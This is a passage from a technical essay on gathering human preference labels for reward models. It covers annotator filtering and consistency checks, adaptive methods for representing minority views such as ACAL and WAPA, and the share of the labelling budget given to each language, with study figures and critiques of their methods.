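A developer who doesn't know about teacher selection can produce the same result by removing low-quality annotators. Removal gives a person's labels no weight, just as $\beta=0$ does. Weighting labels by a reliability score, which Ghafouri and colleagues describe as a softer option, works like an intermediate $\beta$. A filter that tests agreement with the majority uses nearly the same criterion as teacher selection.

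Ghafouri and colleagues instead measured how much each annotator's own ratings varied. In their study of harm ratings, described earlier, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and made the data stricter, even though this method seems safer because it doesn't compare annotators with each other.

Their measure of inconsistency may explain part of this. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in randomly chosen sets of that person's ratings. Someone who rates a request for self-harm methods at 90 and a question about warning signs at 10 will look inconsistent on that theme, although both ratings make sense. The filter may therefore have removed some people because they distinguished between prompts on the same theme.

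The 18.6% may also overstate the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. In the detailed analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the headline figure combines the two, removing inconsistent annotators accounts for only about 11 of the 18.6 percentage points. They report no comparison with a randomly chosen half, which would show how many verdicts change by chance. They also don't establish whether filtering improves the finished reward model.

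A developer who filters annotators should compare the majority verdicts before and after. If the verdicts move mostly in one direction, the filter, whatever its purpose, has changed the values in the data.

### Separating noise from dissent

Before excluding anyone, a developer can check whether a low $\beta$ comes from carelessness or from different values. The simplest check is to refit $\beta$ while allowing negative values. Random clicking gives values scattered around zero, so a clearly negative value means the person systematically disagrees or has misread the instructions.

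**Repeated items** show whether people answer consistently. Someone who clicks at random gives the same answer twice 50% of the time. Someone who picks one response with 95% probability repeats their choice about 90% of the time, whether or not others agree. At 73% probability, the repeat rate is only 61%, which is hard to tell from chance with 20 repeats, so the repeated comparisons should be ones on which people have firm views. When repeating a comparison, the developer should also swap the positions of the two responses, or a person who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent.

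Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and say that judging an individual takes 15 to 20 repeats. At those rates, a person would have to answer about 190 to 400 items, far more than the median of 67 comparisons in Community Alignment. The developer can limit the added work by giving extra repeats only to people it is about to exclude.

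People who answer inconsistently may still have a real opinion. Among the inconsistent PRISM ratings described earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues judged that all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk reflected no real opinion, but they did not judge this of any of the four cases about contested values. One person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Developers should therefore measure consistency separately for small talk and for questions about values.

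**Agreement within a group** shows whether people with a low $\beta$ have something in common. The developer can fit a reward model to half of them and use it to predict the other half's choices on the pilot's shared comparisons. If they are all clicking at random, the predictions will be right about 50% of the time. A clearly higher figure means they share a view that the main reward model lacks. This is only a suggestion, as I know of no study that has tried it on annotators rejected by teacher selection. A lone dissenter would fail this test and could only show consistency on repeated items.

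**Stated reasons** can settle cases that the numbers don't. The developer can ask for a sentence of explanation on a few comparisons, or interview 10 to 20 annotators, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose for important datasets. Reasons also reveal when annotators interpret the instructions differently, which the other tests miss. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both will apply their reading consistently. In that case the developer should rewrite the instructions before concluding that the annotators' values differ. Reviewers should check only whether a reason refers to the responses. If they also judge whether it is persuasive or well written, they will end up filtering annotators by education.

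| Annotator | $\beta$ if it can be negative | Repeats their own choices | Agrees with others who have a low $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Near zero | About half the time | About half the time |
| Holds opposite values | Clearly negative | Usually | Usually, if they share those values |
| Holds unrelated values | Near zero | Usually | Usually, if they share those values |
| Misread the instructions as asking for the worse response | Clearly negative | Usually | Only if they made the same mistake; reasons will reveal it |

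Developers can still use $\beta$ for people who pass these tests, but they should measure it against a reward fitted to people with similar values, so that it reflects carelessness more than disagreement. They should also assign a share of comparisons to annotators at random. Random assignment provides data to correct a mistaken $\beta$ and, as with random pairs, makes later reweighting possible.

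## Choose annotators to cover minority views

An algorithm that selects annotators by their rationality parameter soon stops asking people who disagree with the shared reward. But its records of who tends to disagree can also be used to send those people more questions. There is also a mathematical argument that fair representation sometimes requires adaptive collection, because when each person answers only a few questions, a list fixed in advance can fail to reveal a minority view at all.

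### Why a fixed list of questions can fail

Polis is an open-source platform for public consultations, where participants write comments and vote on whether they agree with other people's. A Polis discussion about ride-sharing rules in Taiwan produced 197 comments, and the average participant voted on about 5% of them. Organisers need a handful of comments that represent everybody. If 51% of people agree with one set of comments and 49% agree with another, a list of the most popular comments will come entirely from the first set.

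Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, studied how many votes it takes to do better. Their minimum standard is justified representation. If there are $n$ participants and $k$ places on the list, any group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve the same comment is large enough to deserve a place. Write $A_i$ for the comments that person $i$ approves and $W$ for the chosen list. The list provides justified representation if, for every group $V$,

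$$|V|\ge\frac{n}{k}\ \text{ and }\ \bigcap_{i\in V}A_i\neq\varnothing\quad\Longrightarrow\quad A_i\cap W\neq\varnothing\ \text{ for some } i\in V.$$

When there are ten places to fill and a tenth of the participants agree on something, at least one of them must get something they approve of. This standard is weak because the rest of that group can be left with nothing they approve of.

Suppose half the participants approve only comment 1, the other half approve only comments 2 and 3, and the organisers can choose two comments. They must include comment 1 to represent the first half. But all three comments have 50% approval, so if no participant votes on more than one of them, the organisers can't tell them apart, and a random pair will include comment 1 only two times in three. With 197 comments there are 19,306 pairs, and organisers who plan every question in advance don't know which pairs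 matter.

Longer lists make the problem much worse. Halpern and colleagues proved that for some values of $k$, the number of queries any fixed plan needs grows at least as fast as $m^{11}$, where $m$ is the number of comments. Doubling the number of comments multiplies that minimum by 2,048. This holds even if each query reveals how the entire population would vote on the comments in it.

Their adaptive method needs only slightly more than twice as many participants when the number of comments doubles. It relies on a score that gives each person one point for the first listed comment they approve, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on:

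$$\text{score}(W)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{|A_i\cap W|}\right).$$

1. Start with any $k$ comments.
2. Show them to new participants, drawn at random, together with some of the other comments.
3. Find the comment that would raise the score most if it joined the list, and swap it for the listed comment that the score can best spare.
4. Repeat until no addition would raise the score by more than about $1/k$.

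In the example, a list containing comments 2 and 3 scores 0.75, because half the participants get 1.5 points and the other half get none. Replacing comment 3 with comment 1 gives every participant 1 point and raises the score to 1.

This is the strongest argument I know of that adaptivity can serve fairness. The method chooses only the comments adaptively and draws participants at random, so everyone also has an equal chance of being asked, which is one of the four standards of fair treatment described earlier.

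The theorem describes how the requirements grow, but it is a poor guide to how many participants to recruit. For 197 comments, five places, 20 votes per person and 95% confidence, the formula for the adaptive method gives more than four billion participants, although the resulting guarantee is stronger than justified representation. The number falls to about 13 million if groups must be twice as large to qualify.

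Real discussions are easier than the worst case. Halpern and colleagues ran simulations on 13 Polis datasets with between 87 and 1,000 participants, each casting 20 votes. A refined version of the method, which reuses old votes and shows promising comments more often, passed a test sufficient to establish the guarantee in 83% of cases. Listing the most popular comments passed in 62%, even with access to every vote. The simulations used software to fill in missing votes. They also didn't include a fixed plan with the same number of votes, so they don't show how much of the success came from adaptivity.

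The result is about choosing a list, whereas a reward model scores every response. It would apply most directly to choosing a set of candidate responses. A developer could use the method to find four responses that cover the views in the population. Taking the four highest-scoring responses would repeat the mistake of listing the most popular comments.

### Seek out unusual annotators

Annotator-Centric Active Learning (ACAL) adapts the choice of people. van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, took their aim from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair society does as much as it can for its worst-off members. Here the worst-off are annotators whose labels the model predicts badly. In the ordinary active learning that they used for comparison, an algorithm picks a text and collects every available annotator's label.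 ACAL picks one annotator for each text, using one of these strategies:

- **Label minority** finds the rarest label in the data so far and picks the person who has used it most.
- **Semantic diversity** picks the person whose earlier texts least resemble the new one.
- **Representation diversity** summarises each person by the texts they have labelled and the labels they gave, then picks the person least like the other available annotators.

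Selecting for semantic diversity spreads each annotator's work over different subjects without using anyone's answers. This can reveal more about a dissenter but doesn't particularly help to find one.

The researchers replayed labels from three existing collections. DICES, the chatbot safety data described earlier, has 172 annotators in its full version and about 73 labels per conversation. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus has 23 annotators and about four labels per tweet, and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus has 7,807 annotators and about three labels per comment.

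Van der Meer and colleagues measured fairness by scoring the model against each annotator's own labels, using F1 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100), and averaging the lowest tenth of the scores. The table gives these averages for when the algorithm picked the texts by uncertainty. The tweet task was to spot the moral value of care, and the hate speech task was to rate how dehumanising a comment was.

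| Who labelled each text | DICES | Tweets | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator, at random | 16.7 | 37.7 | 0 |
| One annotator, by label minority | 15.5 | 42.3 | 0 |
| One annotator, by semantic diversity | 18.4 | 39.9 | 0 |
| One annotator, by representation diversity | 16.9 | 35.7 | 0 |
| Everyone available | 11.7 | 35.7 | 0 |
| Full dataset, no selection | 12.3 | 37.7 | 0 |

The label minority strategy scored highest on the tweets but lowest of the one-annotator strategies on DICES, so no strategy did best throughout. Picking one annotator at random on DICES beat training on the full dataset by more than four points, so most of the improvement there did not come from seeking out minority views.

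The best DICES score may also be due to chance. Each DICES batch was large enough to include all 792 training conversations, so picking conversations at random or by uncertainty selected the same ones. Semantic diversity still scored 16.4 with random picking and 18.4 with uncertainty. If the order of the conversations or chance variation between runs can move the score by two points, semantic diversity's lead of 1.7 over randomly chosen annotators is weak evidence that it works better.

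Seeking out minority views can make a model fit the overall mix of labels less well, as a second measure shows. This measure compares the mix of labels the model predicts with the labels people gave, and lower is better. On DICES, choosing annotators by representation diversity rather than at random improved the score from 0.453 to 0.370 for the tenth of annotators with the worst scores, but worsened it from 0.100 to 0.142 for the overall mix of labels on each conversation.

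van der Meer and colleagues explain the zeros for hate speech by the high level of disagreement in those data. The number of labels per person offers a simpler explanation. The average annotator labelled about seven comments in the whole collection, and the test set held a tenth of the comments, so most people in it would have had only one or two labels there. Anyone whose one label the model got wrong scored zero. A developer who wants to report results for the worst-served tenth needs more test labels per person than that.

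The researchers conclude that ACAL needs a large and diverse pool of annotators. In a replay, a strategy can choose only among people who labelled the text in the original project. For each text, that meant dozens of people on DICES but only three or four in the other collections. The label savings partly fit the researchers' conclusion. ACAL's best models on DICES used 30–38% fewer labels than the full dataset, while ordinary active learning saved almost nothing. On the tweets, ACAL saved less than 6%. It saved up to 63% on the hate speech task, but ordinary active learning saved almost as much.

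Choosing annotators to capture minority views can also overrepresent those views. van der Meer and colleagues compared the disagreement among the labels collected for each DICES conversation with the disagreement among all its labels. Late in the process, the two roughly matched for 64% of conversations when annotators were chosen at random, 57% under label minority, and only 17% under representation diversity, which mostly overestimated the disagreement. If 10% of annotators prefer cautious answers and the algorithm is four times as likely to pick them as the others, they supply 31% of the labels, and a single model fitted to all the labels will be more cautious than the population.

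A developer can correct for this if each person's probability of being picked is known, but all three strategies pick only the top-ranked person, so everyone else has a probability of zero. Picking people at random with unequal odds would allow the correction.

These strategies also don't distinguish dissent from carelessness. An annotator who clicks at random differs from the others and often uses rare labels, so label minority and representation diversity may both favour them. Repeated items and the other checks described earlier are therefore as useful before seeking annotators out as before excluding them.

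### A separate output for each annotator

The algorithm can also choose people by using a model that predicts each annotator's labels separately. *ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) gave a language model one output per annotator on top of shared layers. The algorithm then chose both a text and the person to label it.

The separate outputs make it possible to measure several kinds of uncertainty. **Individual entropy** measures how uncertain the prediction of one person's answer is. **Group entropy** adds up everyone's outputs and measures how uncertain the combined prediction is. **Vote variance** measures how evenly the predicted answers split, so it is highest when the model predicts that half the annotators will disagree with the other half.

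Wang and Plank tested these rules on 1,120 tweets about Brexit, each labelled for hate speech by the same six people, and on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by at least three of 18 people. Models with separate outputs predicted the majority label about as well as the best single-output methods, and were much better at predicting which texts people would disagree about. Accuracy levelled off after the algorithm had collected about 30% of the labels. In one example, vote variance reached an F1 score of 52.3 at that stage, compared with 55.8 for training on the full dataset.

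The best rule depended on the data. Individual entropy worked well on the Gab posts but not on the tweets, while group entropy did reasonably well on both. In early tests, asking every available annotator about each selected text also worked better than asking one annotator per text about more texts. This differs from ACAL's approach, but the two studies used different models and data, so we can't tell from them which is better.

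Such a model needs many labels from each annotator. A pool of six or 18 people can supply them, but few annotators in a preference dataset label that much. Wang and Plank also note that the developer must know who gave each label, and that the same people must stay available. They leave open whether uncertainty learned from one group of annotators carries over to another.

### What inferred answers do to dissenters

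A cheaper approach is to question a few people and infer everybody else's answers. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, call their version adaptive group elicitation. Each round works as follows:

1. A fine-tuned language model estimates how much the answers to each available question would reduce uncertainty about a separate set of target questions. The algorithm adds this up over the whole population and picks the question with the largest total.
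2. A graph neural network, which passes information between linked records, connects people to their demographic traits and previous answers. It describes each person by a list of numbers, and people with similar lists should answer alike.
3. The algorithm sorts people into clusters and asks the person at the centre of each one.
4. The network infers the answers of everyone else. The system adds these to the record alongside the real answers and begins the next round.

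The researchers trained the system on survey respondents from the southern United States and tested it on respondents from the West. On the Cooperative Election Study, a national survey, they asked 10% of respondents per round. After one round, the system's accuracy on the target questions was 17.1% higher in relative terms than that of the best alternative, and after four rounds it was 12.6% higher.

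The algorithm can miss dissenters because it asks the most typical member of a cluster, the person at its centre. At first the network knows only people's demographic traits, which earlier sections showed to be a poor guide to an individual's opinions. Suppose 90 people in a cluster of 100 prefer a blunt answer and ten prefer a cautious one. The person at the centre will probably be one of the 90. If the network then records the most likely answer for everyone else, the preference for caution will be missing from the data, even though 90% of the recorded answers will be correct.

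Recording a random draw from the predicted percentages would preserve the total number of dissenters but mostly misidentify them. On average, nine of the ten dissenters would still appear as supporters of the blunt answer, and nine other people would appear as dissenters. An annotator-aware model trained on that record would learn very little about who dissents.

The algorithm also puts small groups at a disadvantage when it chooses questions, because it favors those that provide the most total information across the population. A question that provides one bit of information about each person in 3% of the population, and nothing about everyone else, averages 0.03 bits per person, so the algorithm ranks it below a question that provides 0.05 bits about each person. The proof that the algorithm performs close to the best possible also assumes that no question is informative only about an arbitrarily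 small niche. Ding and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that they want to learn about the group as a whole.

Their results include some direct evidence of the downside. They identified the 5% of respondents for whom the model's predictions improve most when it is given their real answers.

| Share of people asked per round | Accuracy, everyone | Accuracy, hardest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8% | 32.2% |
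| 30% | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| 50% | 50.7% | 56.1% |

Asking five times as many people raised overall accuracy by about two points, but it raised accuracy for the hardest 5% by nearly 24 points. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the 5%. Still, a developer who tracked only overall accuracy would see little reason to ask more than 10% of people.

Halpern and colleagues considered inferring missing votes from those of similar people, but thought this unlikely to give the kind of guarantee they proved for real votes. Inferred answers are still useful for deciding whom to ask next, provided the developer stores them separately from real ones. If the developer also asks a random member of each cluster, as well as the one at its centre, dissenters have some chance of correcting the answers inferred for them.

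### The objective in Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition

In October 2026, several members of the same team published Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), which addresses more explicitly who benefits. Ding and colleagues assume that an AI model predicts every person's choice on every comparison, and that the developer can afford to replace some of the predictions with real labels. They study how to choose the people whose predicted choices should be replaced.

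There are $N$ people and $M$ comparisons for each. For person $i$ and comparison $j$, $\hat p_{ij}$ is the AI's estimate of the chance that the person prefers the first response, and $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. If $S$ is the set of labels the developer buys, and $S_i$ is the set of comparisons for which it buys person $i$'s label, the person's label utility is

$$U_i(S)=1-\sum_{j\notin S_i}\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_{ij}-\hat p_{ij})^2\big]}{M}.$$

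A guess of 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.09 if the person prefers the first response and 0.49 if they prefer the second. A real label receives no penalty. Label utility therefore measures how accurately the training data represent a person, not how well the finished model serves them.

The developer then chooses the labels that maximise welfare, which combines everyone's label utilities:

$$J(S)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,h_\rho\big(U_i(S)+\varepsilon\big),\qquad h_\rho(u)=\begin{cases}u^\rho/\rho & \rho\neq0\\ \log u & \rho=0.\end{cases}$$

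The constant $\varepsilon$, set to 0.5 in the main experiments, keeps the formula defined when utility is zero. The formula has two controls:

- **Group priority, $\gamma$**, multiplies the weight $w_i$ of everyone in a group that the developer names. At $\gamma=1$ all weights are equal, and at $\gamma=2$ each member counts twice as much as other people.
- **Concern for the worst served, $\rho$**, is at most 1. At $\rho=1$ and $\gamma=1$, welfare is the plain average. Lower values give more weight to improvements for people with low label utility.

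At $\rho=-5$, an improvement for someone with a label utility of 0.77 counts about 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.87. Ding and colleagues proved that if $\rho$ is low enough and one selection is strictly best for the worst-served person, the formula picks that selection whatever the group weights are. They also proved that if groups don't overlap and the budget is large enough to give each one a minimum average label utility, some set of group weights will achieve that minimum. The theorem doesn't specify these weights, which depend on preferences that the labels haven't yet revealed.

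### The greedy rule

The algorithm has to estimate how wrong each guess is before buying the label. It asks three larger AI models for their own predictions and averages them into $\hat\mu_{ij}$. The expected cost of leaving the original guess in place is then

$$s_{ij}=\hat\mu_{ij}(1-\hat p_{ij})^2+(1-\hat\mu_{ij})\hat p_{ij}^2=(\hat p_{ij}-\hat\mu_{ij})^2+\hat\mu_{ij}(1-\hat\mu_{ij}).$$

The first term after the second equals sign is large when the small model disagrees with the larger ones, and the second is large when the larger models are unsure. The increase in welfare from buying a label is approximately

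$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\times w_i\times\big(\hat U_i(S)+\varepsilon\big)^{\rho-1},$$

where $\hat U_i$ is the person's estimated label utility. At each step, the algorithm adds the label with the largest increase to its list and updates that person's estimated utility, until the budget runs out.

This greedy method finds the best overall selection as long as the predictions stay fixed, which greedy methods often fail to do. Each person's labels add less and less to estimated welfare as the algorithm works through them from most to least valuable, and a label for one person doesn't affect anyone else's utility. Choosing the largest available increase at each step therefore gives the largest total increase. The proof covers only estimated welfare, so the selection may not be the best one if the estimates are wrong.

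Entropy can miss confident mistakes that WAPA finds. Suppose the small model gives a 95% chance that someone prefers a blunt answer, while the larger models average 30%. The small model's prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits but an expected squared error of 0.63. For a second comparison, where the small model and the larger models all give 50%, the entropy is 1 bit and the expected squared error is 0.25. WAPA therefore ranks the first comparison above the second, the reverse of the entropy ranking. Someone with unusual views may have many comparisons like the first.

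### Who gained from the selected labels

The main tests used Roleplay, a public collection of synthetic personas with model-generated preferences. The African set has 77 personas with 612 comparisons each. Ding and colleagues collected 20% of the labels, or 9,424, and measured label utility as a percentage. The worst tenth is the tenth of personas with the lowest utility under each method, while the priority group is a fixed random tenth of the personas.

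| How the labels were chosen | Mean | Worst tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels bought | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Entropy | 86.8 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
| WAPA, $\gamma=1$, $\rho=1$ | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, $\gamma=2$, $\rho=-5$ | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Entropy-based selection raised the mean from random selection's 85.5 to 86.8 but left the worst tenth at 81.8. It raised the worst tenth by at most 0.6 points in the Asian, European and North American sets.

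Entropy did worse still on OpinionQA, which contains survey answers from real Americans. Its mean and its result for the worst tenth were lower than random selection's in three of four regions. WAPA beat both methods on both measures in every region.

Most of the benefit to the worst-served personas came from estimating errors better. With $\gamma=1$ and $\rho=1$, WAPA maximises the plain average without prioritising any persona, yet it raised the worst tenth by 5.7 points over random selection on the African set. Lowering $\rho$ to −5 with equal weights added only 0.08 to 0.29 points across the four main Roleplay sets. The worst-served personas had the most mistakes to correct, so a rule that found mistakes efficiently also helped them.

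Group priority had a much larger effect on the allocation. With $\rho=1$, doubling the priority group's weight gave that tenth of the personas more than a third of the budget. With a third of the budget on the African set, each of the group's seven members would get about 450 of its 612 comparisons, compared with about 90 for each other persona. The group's label utility rose by 9 to 10 points, while the mean and the worst tenth both fell.

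Doubling a group's weight can more than double its share of labels, because it halves the expected cost at which a member's comparison qualifies, and many comparisons may lie just below the old threshold. A developer should check the resulting label counts before paying for the labels. Lowering $\rho$ to −5 as well as doubling the weight reduced the imbalance, because each label raised the group's utility and made its next label less urgent. It also raised the worst tenth by 1.2 to 1.5 points compared with doubling the weight alone.

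Giving priority to the people who are worst served at the start doesn't always help those who are worst served at the end. When Ding and colleagues prioritized the tenth of personas with the lowest estimated utility at the start, that group gained 3.3 to 3.8 points at $\gamma=2$ and $\rho=-5$, compared with the plain average. The worst tenth at the end, which could include different personas, lost 0.2 to 0.6 points.

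### The effect on the trained model

Better labels matter only if they improve the trained model, so Ding and colleagues used DPO to train a small language model on all the comparisons, with the AI's guesses filling in wherever they had not purchased a label. The model received a description of each persona, so it could learn different preferences for different people. They then tested its predictions on new comparisons.

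WAPA did better than random selection and entropy. On the African set, the worst tenth of personas reached 81.2, compared with 79.6 under random selection and 79.7 under entropy. Training on real labels for every comparison gave 81.8. In a small blind test on two of the sets, 13 human raters ranked responses from the WAPA-trained model above those from models trained with random selection or entropy. But the raters judged how well the responses suited a written persona, and did not speak for the people such personas are supposed to represent.

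The welfare settings themselves made almost no difference. These are the trained model's results on the African set:

| $\gamma$ | $\rho$ | Mean | Worst tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84.74 | 81.12 | 84.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 84.72 | 81.25 | 83.90 |
| 1 | −5 | 84.77 | 81.21 | 83.98 |
| 2 | −5 | 84.77 | 81.23 | 83.98 |

No measure varied by more than 0.13 points on either set tested, African or North American. At $\rho=1$, doubling the priority group's weight raised its label utility by at least nine points but lowered the trained model's accuracy for that group by about 0.1 points on both sets. With one training run per setting, that drop could be chance, but the large gain in label utility clearly did not carry over to the model's accuracy.

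This result gives reason to doubt that buying more of a group's labels will protect it. This is partly because label utility counts every purchased label as a complete success, while the trained model has to generalise to new comparisons. After hundreds of labels from one persona, another label from that persona may teach the model little. The model also shares its parameters across personas, so labels from outside the group can improve predictions for its members.

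The test was also unlikely to show much difference, because replacing every AI guess with a real label improved the mean on the African set by only 1.65 points. The priority group was a random selection of personas, so its members had no reason to share distinctive values. A group that did share them, and that the AI consistently misjudged, could benefit much more from extra labels. When Ding and colleagues repeated their comparison of selection methods with a larger Llama model, real labels improved the mean by about six points, but they didn't vary the welfare settings in that comparison.

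The result also does not show that allocation is harmless in a pooled reward model. If a tenth of the annotators supplied a third of the labels, they would pull the shared scores towards their own preferences.

### What remains untested with real annotators

WAPA chooses the entire batch before any annotator answers. It updates its estimates of how well each person is served using only AI predictions fixed at the start. The experiments therefore don't show what would happen if early answers from real people changed whom the developer asked next. They also rely on stored labels, which are always available, whereas real annotators get tired, drop out and contradict themselves.

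The synthetic labels may make the method look better than it is. Models generated the Roleplay preferences, and other models estimated where the guesses about those preferences were wrong. The preferences of real minorities could be harder for all these models to predict. The OpinionQA results are reassuring because people gave the survey answers, but the researchers did not train a model on them, and survey questions aren't choices between AI responses.

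The most serious risk is an error that all the models share. Suppose the small model and the three larger ones all predict a 90% chance that members of a religious minority prefer a warning attached to an answer about their customs, when only 10% do. The estimated loss from keeping the guess is 0.09, but the true loss is 0.73. WAPA would estimate these people's label utility on such questions at 0.91 when it was 0.27, so giving strong priority to the worst served would direct labels to other people.

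Real answers from 20 randomly chosen members of the group would reveal the mistake, because the standard error on the true cost would be about 0.05, far smaller than the gap between 0.09 and 0.73. Before running WAPA, a developer could collect such a sample from every group and use it instead of the AI's estimate of how well each group is served.

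## Divide the labelling budget among languages

Annotators can judge only responses they can read, so every language needs its own annotators and its own share of the labels. In most public preference data, nobody chose that share. It depended on who visited a website or whose old conversations supplied the prompts.

### Which languages the data contain

LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 comparisons in July 2025 and said its recent data was slightly more than half English and covered over 100 languages. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) counted 135,634 votes in the public files, of which 52.5% were in English, 10.2% in Polish, 6.8% in Russian and 5.4% in Chinese. Polish has nearly twice as many votes as Chinese, although Chinese has more than twenty times as many speakers.

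These shares can change quickly. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which covers the site's first nine months, reports that English made up 77% of the data and Chinese 5%, with every other language below 2%. Polish's share therefore grew at least fivefold in about a year and a half. The site uses an adaptive rule only to choose which models to compare. *Search Arena* (2025), a similar collection for assistants that search the web, is 58.3% English, 11.8% Russian and 7.0% Chinese.

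A language's share of votes can also differ from its share of voters. About 30% of the votes in LMArena's 2025 release came from the second or a later round of a session, and one session reached 118 rounds, so a few enthusiasts could supply a noticeable part of a small language's data.

*Whose Facts Count?* (2026) compared the languages of 600 conversations from an earlier Arena collection with estimates of the languages that internet users speak. English made up 76.3% of the conversations, but an estimated 25.9% of internet users speak it. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian were used in one conversation each. French accounted for 1.5% of that Arena collection, and the French government responded to the shortage by opening its own comparison site, described in *compar:IA* (2026). The site has gathered several hundred thousand French prompts and interactions, though its users are still self-selected.

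Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, recruited annotators by language instead. Their dataset for the chip company NVIDIA has 40,476 comparisons, of which 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators took part, from 77 countries and regions:

| Part of the dataset | Where the most annotators lived |
|---|---|
| General questions, in English | US 57.3%, UK 16.9%, Canada 10.8% |
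| Code, in English | US 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4% |
| Other languages | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0%, US 5.6% |

Recruiting by language ensured that fluent people gave the labels, but the choice of prompts determined how many labels each language got. Wang and colleagues took the multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023, and roughly kept its mix of languages. Chinese makes up 30.2% of the multilingual part, and Indonesian makes up 2.1%, which is about 170 comparisons.

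The dataset is also a poor basis for comparing values across languages. One company supplied the English annotators and another supplied the rest. The English annotators mostly gave strong verdicts and the others mostly weak ones, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the companies' training or to easier prompts. The researchers also kept only the three labels that agreed best on each comparison, and dropped the comparison if those still differed widely. This removes careless labels, but also some of the questions that divide speakers of a language.

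### What native annotators contribute

For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, along with native speakers' ratings of about 31,700 responses. They first searched existing collections in those languages and found little they could use. In one, only 457 of 14,210 Arabic examples were about culture. They then asked native speakers studying abroad to write questions about social norms and everyday knowledge, using online posts about culture shock for ideas. Translating English prompts would probably not have produced such questions.

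Guo and colleagues used these ratings to train several models with DPO. On a 10-point scale, the average score of Gemma2-9B's answers rose from 6.49 to 6.89 in Chinese, from 5.33 to 5.84 in Arabic and from 5.09 to 5.28 in Japanese. Mistral-7B barely improved in Chinese or Japanese. The cultural data also worked better than generic preference data, including an Arabic set about three times as large and a Japanese set 17 times as large. But those sets were synthetic and translated from English, and the test questions were about culture, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using native annotators.

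Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators supplied the main ratings, and nine others rated samples as a check. Krippendorff's alpha between the two sets of annotators was between 0.84 and 0.92, far above the roughly 0.2 for safety ratings in DICES. Such high agreement suggests that the ratings mostly reflect common knowledge, such as how to behave at a funeral. Two well-informed people can supply that knowledge, but they can't show how opinions differ among hundreds of millions of Arabic speakers.

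*INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) is a preference dataset for Indonesian, which more than 200 million people speak. Fluent speakers wrote or adapted 522 prompts, and two groups of native annotators rated five responses to each, which gave 4,099 comparisons. Agreement between the groups was again high, at 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge that they had few annotators, from a narrow range of backgrounds. The dataset can therefore be used to test whether a reward model recognises good Indonesian, but it is much weaker evidence of what Indonesians want from an assistant.

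### How reward models perform across languages

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of reward models across languages in *M-REWARDBENCH*. They translated an English benchmark into 23 languages with Google Translate, and people checked the translations. Language models that write out a verdict were on average 3% less accurate than in English. Reward models that output a score lost more than 8%, and the worst lost more than 13%. One scoring model was right 79.8% of the time in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew. Among the ten best models, the average loss was about 6 points on chat and safety questions but 2.3 points on reasoning, where answers are easier to verify.

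*CroCo* (2026) found that recent reward models and judges beat the 2024 results. In *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025), the small model Qwen3-4B averaged 84.5% across the 23 languages, above the best 2024 average of 83.5%, but it still scored 3.5 points higher in English (88.0%). For the larger Qwen3-8B, the gap was 2.2 points.

Qwen3-4B scored only 68.8% on IndoPref's native prompts, so a good score on translated questions doesn't guarantee a good score on questions that speakers write themselves. This doesn't prove that native prompts are harder, because part of the difference may come from the responses being closer in quality. *MENLO* (2025), which tested how native-like responses sound in 47 language varieties, found that AI judges did worse than human annotators.

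The most recent of these tests shows how easily annotators' habits can look like differences between languages. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, asked people to compare responses in seven languages and tested how well 12 AI judges predicted their choices. The judges' median score was 56.2 out of 100 in Hindi and between 35.4 and 44.5 in the other languages, including English. But the judges were bad at predicting ties, and Hindi annotators called only 2.0% of pairs a tie on overall quality, while Urdu annotators called 33.5% a tie. Spoken Hindi and Urdu are closely related, and each comparison had a single annotator, so a few people's habits may explain much of the difference. Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing such gaps to language alone.

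Average scores are an even less reliable guide than accuracy. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that reward models and AI judges, given the same content in 23 languages, tended to score it higher in languages with less training text. Bradley–Terry training doesn't prevent this, since it sets only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. A developer who prioritises the language with the lowest average reward could therefore pick the wrong one.

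### Worse accuracy or different values?

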